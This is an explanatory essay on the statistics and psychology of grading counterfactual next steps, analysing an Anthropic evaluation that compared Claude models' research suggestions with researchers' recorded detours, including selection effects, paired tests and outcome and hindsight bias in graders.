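# Grading untaken paths when comparing AI judgment against recorded human decisions

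## What does it mean for a step nobody took to be better?

Some evaluations of AI models use records of human work to compare a model's judgment with a person's. The evaluator picks a moment in the record when the person had to choose what to do next, shows the model everything up to that moment, and asks what it would do. A grader, either a person or another model, then decides whether the person's step or the model's was better. The model's win rate is the share of these moments at which the grader prefers the model's step.

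The method uses real decisions and takes little effort, since nobody has to redo the work. But the record shows only what happened after the person's step. Nobody took the model's step, so any comparison sets an observed result against one that somebody has to estimate. Statisticians, medical researchers and philosophers worked on this problem long before language models existed, and most of the tools for it come from them.

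*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 report on how far AI systems already do AI research, describes a test of this kind. One of the problems its researchers had been working on was a training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data) that kept crashing. The example used throughout is based on that problem, but its details are invented. A run has crashed three times overnight. The engineer suspects a shortage of memory and raises the memory limit. A model, given the same logs, would have checked the last configuration change, which a colleague made to the run's settings the afternoon before. The moment of choice is the decision point. Raising the limit is the recorded step, and checking the configuration, with whatever would have followed from it, is the untaken branch.

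### One result per decision

The standard notation comes from the theory of potential outcomes, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 for randomised experiments and Donald Rubin later extended to causal questions in general. For each action *a* open to the engineer, write Y(*a*) for the result that would follow if the engineer took it. Let Y be 1 if the run is stable by evening and 0 if it is not. The decision point then has two potential outcomes, Y(memory) and Y(config), and the advantage of the model's step is the difference

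Y(config) − Y(memory),

which can be +1, 0 or −1. The engineer raised the limit, so the record supplies Y(memory) and nothing else. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: nobody can observe both values on the same unit, and so nobody can observe the effect. Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some other cause. "Raising the limit was a good move" has no definite content until someone says what the alternative was.

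Even a log of every keystroke and memory reading from that day would describe only the branch in which the limit went up, and it would be logically consistent with either value of Y(config). More detail can still make one value much more plausible. If the engineer opened the configuration file two hours later and found a bad setting, most people would conclude that the model's step would have found it sooner. They would be justified, but they would also be assuming that the setting was already wrong at the decision point and that a first look would have caught it.

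Holland describes two general ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The first is to assume stability. A person who flicks a light switch on and off believes they have seen both outcomes because they assume that the room responds the same way each time and that the earlier flick left no trace. A training run restored from a saved copy may come close to meeting these assumptions, but the engineer does not, because they have learned something in the meantime. The second is to estimate the average difference, E[Y(config)] − E[Y(memory)], rather than the difference in a single case, by comparing cases in which people took one step with cases in which they took the other. This comparison is sound if chance decided who took which step. But Holland warns that where effects vary a good deal from case to case, the average may be irrelevant to the one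 case somebody cares about.

Ordinary records lack even that randomisation. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues on structural causal models, systems of equations that describe how each variable depends on others. For almost all such models, data from passive observation do not determine what would happen under a different action. More records of the same kind make estimates of what people did more precise, but they do not resolve what would have happened under the alternative.

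### Three things "better" can mean

Suppose that among 100 decision points that looked just like this one, raising the memory limit would rescue the run in 30 and checking the configuration would lead to a rescue in 60. This time the engineer raised the limit and the run recovered. Was the model's step, checking the configuration, better?

The untaken step was better, by 60% to 30%, given what the engineer could know at the decision point. This is the step's quality at the time, which does not change when the result comes in. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates it with poker, where the correct play is the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. Poker players have a disparaging word, "resulting", for judging a play by its result. Outcome bias, covered below, means letting the result change the grade more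 than it should.

The better step, given what was known at the time, can be one that everyone knows will not turn out best. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, discusses the philosopher Frank Jackson's case of a doctor who has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe A, although she is certain that one of the other two would do better. Similarly, in the crashing run, a half-hour test that separates memory faults from configuration faults is never the quickest route, since anyone who knew the fault would go straight to it, but the test may still be the best step. Some philosophers disagree, including Fred Feldman, whom Mason cites and who holds that the right act is the one that would actually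 have been best. Mason favours the view that accounts for uncertainty, and measures it by what a reasonable person would believe and how they would weigh the odds, which is also a workable standard for a grader.

The answer changes if "better" means better in this case, as things would really have gone. The engineer's step worked, so Y(memory) is 1, and the difference Y(config) − Y(memory) can only be 0 or −1. The model's step can at best tie, even though it had twice the chance of success.

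The likelihood of a tie depends on how often the two steps succeed on the same occasions, which their success rates alone don't determine. The table shows three ways to fill in the hundred cases, all with 30 successes for one step and 60 for the other.

| How the faults are arranged | Both steps work | Only the memory limit works | Only the configuration check works | Neither works | Chance the check works where the limit worked | Chance the check works where the limit failed |
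|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every memory shortage comes from the configuration change | 30 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 100% | 43% |
| The two successes are unrelated | 18 | 12 | 42 | 28 | 60% | 60% |
| Memory faults and configuration faults never coincide | 0 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0% | 86% |

If the configuration change is what made the run hungry for memory, checking it would have worked whenever raising the limit did. If the two faults are rivals, the success of the memory limit proves that the configuration was innocent and the model's step would have failed. Formulas in Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, give the same limits, provided that the choice of step had nothing to do with the hidden fault. With *p* for the success rate of the untaken step and *q* for that of the recorded one, the chance that the untaken step would have worked, after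 the recorded one failed, lies between

max(0, *p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*) and min(*p*, 1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*),

or 43% and 86% here. After a success the range runs from 0 to 100%, which is to say that the rates alone give no information about this case.

Even perfect experiments do not remove the ambiguity. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. These results fit both a drug that does nothing and one that saves a tenth of the patients and kills another tenth. Mueller and Pearl show that records of what patients chose freely can sometimes distinguish the two possibilities. If everyone who could choose survived, whether or not they took the drug, then choice made a difference, so the drug must affect some patients.

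It is also unclear whether there is always a fact about what would have happened. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, asks how a coin would have landed if someone had gone to the pub and tossed it there, and finds it equally absurd to insist on heads or on tails. Even in a world without chance, "if you had gone to the pub" leaves open when and how, and small differences there can grow into large ones later. Hájek holds that such statements are false, while Robert Stalnaker holds that they are indeterminate. A crash with one software fault largely avoids this problem, because the fault either was in the configuration or was not. Asking which of two research directions would have succeeded is much more like asking about the coin. Still, the dispute affects the arithmetic less than one might fear. Watson and Beckers prove that, without further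 assumptions, the bounds are the same whether hidden causes fix every result or some chance remains after all of them. If chance remains and no hidden cause links the two steps, their account picks out the table's middle row, and the figure stays at 60% whatever the recorded step did.

The remaining sense of "better" applies to a policy, which is a rule, possibly random, that assigns an action to each situation. The model's policy is better in this sense if people would get better results on average by following it instead of their own. Over the hundred crashes above, always checking the configuration first gives 60 rescues, compared with the engineer's 30, but a policy also has to cover other situations. Suppose that these crashes make up half of the engineer's work, and that in the other half the engineer succeeds 70% of the time and the model's choices would succeed 20% of the time. The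 engineer's policy then averages 50% and the model's 40%. So for this one decision point, it is true at once that the model's step was better at the time, that it could not have been better in this case, and that the policy behind it is worse on average.

Medical researchers disagree about which of these should count. Mueller and Pearl describe a drug that raises the recovery rate from 21% to 49% in both men and women. By adding records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take it, they infer that the drug saves 28% of women and harms none, while it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. They think a man should know this before deciding. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". No one can observe the same patient's result both with and without the drug, and Dawid and Senn doubt that the unobserved result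 exists unless the world is fully deterministic. They argue that the doctor should compare 49% with 21% and treat everybody, because any other rule that uses the same information yields fewer recoveries.

For someone deciding whether to hand future decisions to a model, Dawid and Senn have the stronger argument, because the average is what that person will get. The single case still matters to an engineer reviewing the crash, who wants to know what would have fixed it. Mason allows for that use, noting that people ask what would have happened in order to learn from mistakes.

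A win rate also differs from an average because it counts wins and ignores their size. Suppose checking the configuration saves ten hours in four cases out of ten and wastes one hour in the other six. It saves 3.4 hours on average, but its win rate is only 40%. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) describes a subtler hypothetical case, where a treatment has a positive average effect although only 49.75% of individuals do better with it.

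Counting which option wins in more cases can also produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct an example with three ways of managing latent tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics give a better result than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics give a better result than strong ones for at least half. Yet leaving patients untreated gives a better result than weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds. They score the six possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (full cure without side effects), and all three options average exactly 3.5. An evaluator who compares several models' steps in pairs could find the same kind of cycle, and would then have no ranking to report.

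### What comes after the step

The value of a step depends on its continuation, meaning who or what carries on the work afterwards. Checking a configuration file, for example, fixes a problem only if someone then notices the bad setting, undoes it and restarts the run. A fuller notation would be Y(*a*, π), where π is the policy used for every later choice.

The 60% in the example depends on an unstated assumption about who takes over after the check. Suppose the check exposes the fault 75% of the time, and whoever takes over then finds a working fix 80% of the time, which gives 60% overall. If whoever takes over could find a fix only 30% of the time, the overall figure would fall to 22.5%. That is below the 30% for raising the limit, so the same check would now be the worse step.

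The engineer's own work followed the recorded step, but the evaluator must choose what follows the untaken one. Having the engineer continue tests whether the model's advice would have helped, while having the model continue tests how it would do in charge. A model that finds good leads but follows them up badly will score very differently on the two tests. Anthropic calls everyday research "largely a chain of these next-step decisions", which is a fair description and also the reason that a step's grade depends on the steps after it. A grader who has only the model's proposed next step must imagine the rest, and two graders who agree about the step may grade it differently without noticing that they imagined different continuations.

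An evaluator has four ways to assess a step nobody took. A grader can read the record and give an opinion on which move was more promising. The evaluator can estimate the step's result from other records in which people at similar decision points did take it, correcting for how likely they were to do so. If the evidence does not support a single figure, the evaluator can bound the result, as with the 43% to 86% above. Sometimes the evaluator can run the other branch by restoring the files as they stood, checking the configuration, and seeing whether the run stays up.

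## How did Anthropic compare Claude's next steps with its researchers' choices?

Anthropic's test relied on a grader's opinion. For *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March of that year in which a researcher and Claude, the company's family of language models, investigated an open-ended problem, such as a crashing training run or a model's bad score on a benchmark. The records came from Claude Code, a program in which Claude reads files, writes code and runs commands at a person's request. In each session, the evaluators found a moment where the researcher took a detour, a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. They collected 129 of these moments.

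They then showed various Claude models only the work up to the detour and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step.

If the crashing run were one of these sessions, the evaluators would cut the record just before the engineer raised the memory limit. The model would propose checking the last configuration change. The grader would then read on to the point, two hours later, where the engineer opened the configuration file and found a bad setting, and would almost certainly prefer the model's step. Because every session in the test recovered, the record usually contains something close to the untaken branch: the direction that eventually worked, which the grader can compare with the model's suggestion. The test leaves out sessions that never recovered, which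 would not offer this comparison.

Showing the grader the ending helps because it would otherwise have to judge for itself which research directions are promising, and current models are not very good at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences between safety research proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. But knowing the ending can also distort a grade.

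The evaluators tested nine models. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Opus 4.6 reached 55%, Opus 4.7 reached 59%, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, reached 64%. In its announcement on the social network X, Anthropic gave a figure of 22% for 2024, which must belong to Claude 3 Haiku, the only one of the nine from that year. The evaluators also ran the test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong. The grader rated the models' suggestions better in only about 20% of those comparisons.

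Anthropic's chart of the results has a line for the "practical ceiling", which is the grader's score for "ideal" answers written by a model that could see the whole session, including the ending. A model could not reach that line through good judgment alone. In the crashing run, the best step at the time might be the half-hour diagnostic test, while the ideal answer would go straight to the bad setting. The gap between a model's score and the ceiling therefore reflects both avoidable mistakes and facts that nobody knew at the time.

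### How precise is 64%?

With 129 moments, 64% means about 83 wins. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

0.64 ± 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 129) = 0.64 ± 0.083,

or roughly 56% to 72%. For Opus 4.5's 51% the interval runs from about 42% to 60%.

Both models faced the same moments, so the right comparison is a paired one, and the overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether the models differ. McNemar's test, the standard choice, uses only the moments on which the grader gave the two models different verdicts. Mythos Preview won about 17 more moments than Opus 4.5. If the verdicts differed on 35 moments, split 26 to 9 in Mythos Preview's favor, two equally good models would produce a gap that large only about 0.6% of the time. If the verdicts differed on 65 moments, split 41 to 24, the figure would be about 5%.

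If one model's wins were independent of the other's, the expected number would be about 65. Some moments are presumably easier than others for every model, so the true number is probably lower, which would make the evidence of improvement stronger. Outsiders cannot count it themselves because Anthropic published totals but not the verdict for each moment.

The smaller steps are much less certain. The rise from 51% to 55% is a difference of five moments. Even if Opus 4.6 had won every moment that Opus 4.5 won and five more, an exact paired test would give a p-value of about 0.06, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The steady rise across four models is stronger evidence than any single step.

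These calculations assume that the moments are independent and the verdicts are correct. If a few researchers or one difficult problem supplied many of the 129 moments, the intervals should be wider. A larger sample would help with that, but it wouldn't correct a grader's bias toward one side.

### Picking moments where the person went wrong

Anthropic says its test "isn't a like-for-like comparison between model and human judgement", because the evaluators deliberately picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Anthropic does use the phrase "like-for-like" for another test in the same report, in which a model has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Both start from the same code and are judged on how fast they make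 it run.

This kind of selection can make the worse chooser look better. Suppose the engineer's step would rescue the run in 60 of 100 crashes and the model's step in only 30, and that the two outcomes are independent. An evaluator who keeps only the crashes where the engineer failed is left with 40. The model's step would still rescue 30% of these, or 12, while the engineer's would rescue none. If the grader goes purely by results and splits ties evenly, the model wins those 12 cases and half of the other 28, for a total of 26 out of 40, or 65%.

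The model's step would also have worked in 18 of the 60 crashes that the engineer fixed. Counting each of those ties as half a win gives the model 9 wins, or 15%. So a model that succeeds half as often as the engineer would score 65% on the engineer's failures and 15% on the engineer's successes, which is not far from Anthropic's 64% and 20%.

More generally, if the model's step works with probability *m*, this grader gives it a win rate of

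(1 + *m*) / 2 on the engineer's failures and *m* / 2 on the engineer's successes.

The engineer's own success rate appears in neither formula. Even a model whose steps never worked would score 50% on the failures.

Anthropic's grader cannot have automatically counted the researchers' detours as losses, since Claude 3 Haiku scored 22%, far below 50%. The grader evidently preferred many of those detours to a weak model's suggestions. This answers the simplest worry, that any suggestion would beat a step known to have gone badly, but it doesn't remove the model's advantage. A model that scores above 50% on these moments may still choose worse than the researchers overall, because the sample leaves out the researchers' good decisions.

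Some of the detours were probably not mistakes either. The evaluators identified them by what happened to the session, and a sensible step can lead nowhere. If an engineer spends half an hour testing for memory faults and finds none, the record looks like a detour even if the test was the best move available. The model's choice is then compared with a good decision that happened not to work out.

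The 64% is also of limited practical use, because the evaluators found the detours by looking back. A researcher about to take a detour does not usually know it, and so would not know when to ask Mythos Preview for advice.

### What would happen on ordinary decisions?

A like-for-like comparison would draw decision points at random. Anthropic's two sets allow a rough guess at the result. Suppose that every moment is either a detour or a strong move, and that a share *p* of them are detours. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong moves, its blended win rate is

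0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*),

which reaches 50% when *p* = 0.30 / 0.44, or about 68%. Researchers would have to go astray at more than two decision points in three before the model's step beat theirs more often than not. For Opus 4.5 the same calculation gives 97%.

The 20% figure is for the models together, and Mythos Preview may well do better than that. The models ranged from 22% to 64% on the detours, so they could also vary widely on the strong moves. The table shows the blended win rate at Anthropic's 20% and at a hypothetical 30%.

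| Share of moments that are detours | Blended win rate if the model wins 20% of strong moves | Blended win rate if the model wins 30% of strong moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 32% |
| 20% | 29% | 37% |
| 50% | 42% | 47% |
| 68% | 50% | 53% |

If the figure for strong moves is 30% instead of 20%, the break-even share of detours falls from 68% to 59%. The uncertainty in the 64% matters about as much. With 20% on strong moves, the break-even share is 83% at the low end of the 64% figure's interval and 58% at the high end. It seems unlikely that experienced researchers take detours at more than half of their decision points, but Anthropic gives no figure for how often they do.

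The calculation also leaves out the many steps in a working session that are neither detours nor notably strong. Nobody has measured the win rate on those steps, where the model and the researcher might often propose the same thing or equally good ones. A win rate also doesn't reflect the size of each win, so a model that avoids a few day-long detours could lose most of the comparisons and still save its users time.

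### What the check on strong moves can detect

Anthropic describes the 127 strong moves as a check on judge bias. The most obvious risk is that a Claude judge would favour suggestions from other Claude models. A judge that always did so would have given the models close to 100% on both sets. This judge gave them about 20% on the strong moves, so it did not always favour them.

A milder lean could survive. Suppose the grader wrongly awards the model a fraction *f* of the verdicts that ought to go to the person. Even if no model ever deserved to win against a strong move, *f* could be no more than 20%. Removing a lean of that size from Mythos Preview's score on the detours gives

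(0.64 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 55%.

The same correction lowers Opus 4.5 from 51% to 39%. If the grader's bias toward the model is the same for every model and in both sets, the check puts a useful limit on that bias, and the models' ranking doesn't change. The assumption could fail, because a grader may be more likely to side with the model when the person's step has visibly gone wrong.

The check is much less useful for detecting a grader that merely follows outcomes, siding with the researcher whenever the session went well and against the researcher whenever it went badly. Strong moves usually lead to good results, so this grader would mostly prefer them to the model's suggestions. A grader that accurately judged each step's quality at the time would do the same, so either one would give the model a low win rate on the 127 moments.

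To tell an accurate grader from one that follows outcomes, an evaluator needs cases where a step's quality doesn't match its outcome. In the example above, the engineer's step had a 60% chance of success but failed, and the model's alternative had a 30% chance. The accurate grader still rates the engineer's step higher, while the one that follows outcomes switches to the model's. A careless step that happened to work would be just as informative. The 129 detours may include some sound decisions that turned out badly, but nobody has labelled them, and anyone doing so would have to judge the steps without seeing how they turned out.

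### The test as a yardstick between models

Anthropic makes a narrower claim for its measure than the headline percentage suggests. It says that the moments are realistic and difficult, and that the researcher's choice at each one is a "useful yardstick" for comparing models over time. The argument is sound for that purpose, because every model faces the same 129 moments and the same recorded steps, so any advantage from the selection applies to all of them. The researcher's step doesn't have to be their best to show that one model is stronger than another. Scores from 22% to 64% also show that the test separates weak models from strong ones.

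Still, a model could raise its score on the detours just by avoiding the obvious choice, because at many of these moments the researcher presumably made that choice and it failed. The same habit would tend to lower its score on the strong moves. A rise from 51% to 64% on the detours is therefore convincing evidence of better judgment only if the score on the strong moves did not fall. Anthropic reports the strong moves only for all the models together, so nobody outside the company can check this.

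The recorded steps were also not purely human, because the researchers were working with Claude and some of the detours may have begun as its suggestions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The experimenters randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time. If researchers defer to Claude even half as readily, a good part of what was recorded as human judgment came from an earlier Claude's advice.

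That would affect the comparison between models as well as the comparison with people. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's best model shortly before the sessions began, so it presumably took part in many of them. Suppose it proposed raising the memory limit, the engineer agreed, and the session went wrong. The evaluators would pick that moment because the advice failed. Given the same logs, Opus 4.5 would quite likely make the same suggestion again, which could at best tie with the engineer's choice. A model that had no part in the session would not have this disadvantage. Some of the 13-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview could come from this effect, but it is hard to say how much without knowing which models assisted in which sessions. Evaluators could remove the effect by excluding moments when the researcher was following Claude's advice, or by testing only models that had no part in the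 sessions.

Little criticism of the test has been published, and it mostly repeats the limits that Anthropic states. The Substack writer saanyaojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, notes that Anthropic chose moments with room for improvement, that the test is narrow and that the judge was a Claude model. She concludes that the result matters but is not yet a clear win for AI over researchers. Anthropic was less careful in its publicity. In its announcement on X, it explained that the researchers had taken a wrong turn, then said that Mythos Preview "improved on humans 64% of the time", without the warning about like-for-like comparison. It added in a follow-up post that it was not yet clear whether Claude could choose the right problems to work on.

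Neither Anthropic nor anyone else appears to have published a repetition of the next-step test. The test is not among the three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a later proposal for keeping the public informed. Those measurements cover how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power.

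An outside group would need access to the sessions to repeat the test, and the sessions contain confidential research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a high level of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even so, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. A table listing only wins and losses, by model and by moment, would reveal very little sensitive information of that kind. It would still let others run the paired test and calculate a separate figure for each model on the strong moves.

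## Does knowing how things turned out distort the grade?

A grader that has read the crashing-run session to the end has the information that raising the memory limit did not help and that the configuration file held a bad setting. This can lower its grade for the engineer's step in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more predictable than it was once it is known, so the grader may conclude that anyone reading the logs should have seen the failure coming. The grader may instead show outcome bias by marking the step down because it didn't work, even though it judges that the higher limit had a good chance of working.

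Hindsight bias is a mistake about a probability, so an evaluator could in principle correct it by telling the grader the true odds, but outcome bias remains even when the grader knows the odds exactly.

### How large the effects are in people

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff had students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know about, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students then gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, a different one for each group, so three of those groups read something false.

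In Fischhoff's study, students who read that the British had won gave a British victory a 57% chance, compared with 34% among students who read no ending. In all 24 of the study's comparisons, across four events, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. At that rate, a failure that had a 40% chance would look about 57% likely to a grader who knew it had happened.

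This difference may be reasonable, since someone who learns that the British won does learn something about such wars, as Fischhoff acknowledges. The results of his follow-up experiments are harder to justify. He asked new students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who had not been told the outcome, knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points. A grader judging how good a decision was when it was made has much the same task, since it must work out what someone else could have expected.

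The ending also changed what the students considered important. According to one line in the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated the line's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.1. Likewise, a grader who knows about the bad setting may find the log entry for the colleague's configuration change glaring, although the engineer read it among many other entries.

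Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce the effect and concluded that the original has low replicability. So 10.8 points is a poor guide to what an evaluator should expect from a particular grader.

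The evidence for outcome bias is firmer. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) stated the odds in each case to isolate the effect that persists when the judge knows them. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, a good result added 0.70 points. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

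Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had.

Much of that gap may arise because people openly believe outcomes should count. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether they should, the average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale, and only 44 people answered below 3. Among those 44, the gap was smaller, at 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. An evaluator who asks only which step was "better" should therefore expect many graders to deliberately consider the outcome.

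The effect also does not appear in every study. In its main analysis, *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* found no support for an earlier result that chance outcomes sway ratings of how ethical a decision was.

Professional training does not seem to prevent this distortion. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anesthesiologists written accounts of 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and showed each reviewer one of the two. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to temporary. The reviewers' task is close to that of a next-step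 grader, who reads a written record of someone else's work, including how it ended, and judges whether the work was reasonable.

### When the outcome is evidence

Some of the anesthesiologists' shift may have been justified. A written account leaves things out, and a permanent injury is a reason to suspect that the care was worse than the account suggests. Baron and Hershey themselves note that when the decision-maker knew things the judge does not, the result is a clue to them. When a space shuttle explodes and the public knows nothing else, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody decided badly.

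Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, argued that other researchers' studies had failed to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring "A" from "if A, then B" and "B". He added that researchers can study judgment by outcomes without deciding whether it is a bias.

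Hershey and Baron have the stronger argument in this exchange when it comes to grading. If bad decisions fail more often than good ones, a failure makes it more likely that the decision was bad, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase. The failure doesn't prove that the decision was bad.

Suppose that sound steps succeed 60% of the time and unsound ones 30%, and that before seeing the ending the grader thinks the engineer's step equally likely to be either. Sound steps fail 40% of the time and unsound ones 70%, so after a failure the probability that the step was sound is

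(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.20 / 0.55 ≈ 36%.

If a grader's estimate falls from 50% to 36% after learning the outcome, the whole drop is justified. If it falls to 20% instead, 14 points of the drop are justified and the other 16 are bias. The size of the justified drop depends on how sure the grader was beforehand.

| Belief that the step was sound, before seeing the ending | After a failure | After a success |
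|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 18% |
| 50% | 36% | 67% |
| 90% | 84% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Learning how a step turned out should not change the grade if the grader already knows everything relevant about the step. Baron and Hershey tested this with gambles for money. They told 40 people that a fair roulette wheel settled every result and that the person choosing had no further information. Participants still rated the choice of a gamble 9.9 points higher, on a scale from −30 to 30, when it paid the better amount. They could not have learned anything about the choice from the result, so the whole difference was bias.

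A failed research session is usually weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because its result also depends on everybody's later steps. Suppose later work spoils half of the successes, whether or not the original step was sound. Sound steps then lead to success 30% of the time and unsound ones 15%, so a failure lowers a 50% belief that the step was sound only to 45%. A success still raises it to 67%, because sound steps remain twice as likely to produce one. In this example, a failure is weak evidence that the researcher chose badly, even though a success is fairly good evidence that they chose well.

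Knowing the outcome can also help a grader notice evidence that was available at the time. If the memory readings were normal before the third crash, the engineer could have seen that a memory shortage was unlikely, but a grader might notice this only after learning that memory was not the cause. Criticizing the engineer for missing this would be fair, because the engineer could have read the same readings. But the grader must also ask how many other readings seemed just as important that morning and turned out to be irrelevant.

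### Do language models do the same?

Researchers have found similar effects in language models, though mostly in tasks other than grading. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reviews two studies. Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment on hindsight in judgements of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the effect size may differ in current ones. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models' judgements shifted toward hindsight when the models had a patient's complete clinical timeline.

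Nakayashiki's own experiment, run in October 2026, covers recent models and controls luck precisely. Many AI agents write themselves lessons after a task and read them before the next one. Nakayashiki tested whether these lessons carry the effects of bad luck into later choices. He built 256 imaginary tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two tools that did the same job. In a log of several hundred earlier runs, one tool had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the more reliable tool and it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model then received the log, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

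Nakayashiki kept only tasks in which the better tool would stay clearly ahead after one more failure, so a single failure never justified switching tools based on their records. Yet with the lesson in memory, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs. That rate was 0.4% when the lesson was replaced with either an irrelevant note or a lesson written after a success. The log and the latest result were identical in all three conditions, so the difference came from the lesson.

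The effect arose mostly where the log had no information about whether failures were independent of one another, so a failure could reasonably have been taken as a sign that the tool had just broken. The effect there was 18 percentage points, compared with about 4 where the log included a statement that failures were one-off events. After the worse tool happened to succeed, the lesson had almost no measurable effect.

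Bad luck affected the next choice in six of the eleven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, by up to 35 percentage points. For the other five (three Claude models and two GPT models), Nakayashiki could rule out an effect of 10 points or more.

This experiment tests lesson-writing, not grading. A model that writes "try the other tool first" after a chance failure has apparently taken the failure as evidence that the choice was bad, but the same model might answer correctly if asked whether the choice had been sound. The variation between models is still a reason to test any grader before relying on it, because how prone one model is to this error is evidently a poor guide to how prone another is.

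### A known failure against an imagined success

The experiments so far concern one decision at a time. A next-step grader compares two, and knowing how things turned out affects their grades differently. The grader sees what followed the recorded step, including every delay, typing error and false lead, but can only imagine what would have followed the untaken step, and tends to imagine the work going smoothly.

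Baron and Hershey's gambles show that people count both the result of a choice and the result of the option not taken when they judge the choice. In one case, a man took a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300, and participants learned what the gamble would have paid. They rated his choice at 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and at 9.3 when it would have paid $300. Over all such cases, the forgone result moved ratings by 5.0 points, about half as much as a result the person got.

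Baron and Hershey point out that in medicine, usually nobody knows what the option not taken would have led to. In a session that recovered, the grader partly knows this, and can easily picture the model opening the configuration file, spotting the bad setting and restarting the run, even though the model might have failed at any of these steps.

How much this matters depends on how much weight the grader gives the result. In the earlier case, the engineer's step had a 60% chance of success but failed, and the model's had a 30% chance. Suppose the grader gives weight *w* to the result and the rest to the step's chance of success. A failure counts as 0, so the engineer's step scores 0.60(1 − *w*). If the grader has no idea how the model's step would have gone, that step still scores 0.30, and the verdict switches to the model only if *w* is more than 50%.

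If the ending lets the grader picture the model's step succeeding, that step scores 0.30(1 − *w*) + *w*. The verdict then switches as soon as

0.30(1 − *w*) + *w* > 0.60(1 − *w*), or *w* > 0.30 / 1.30 ≈ 23%.

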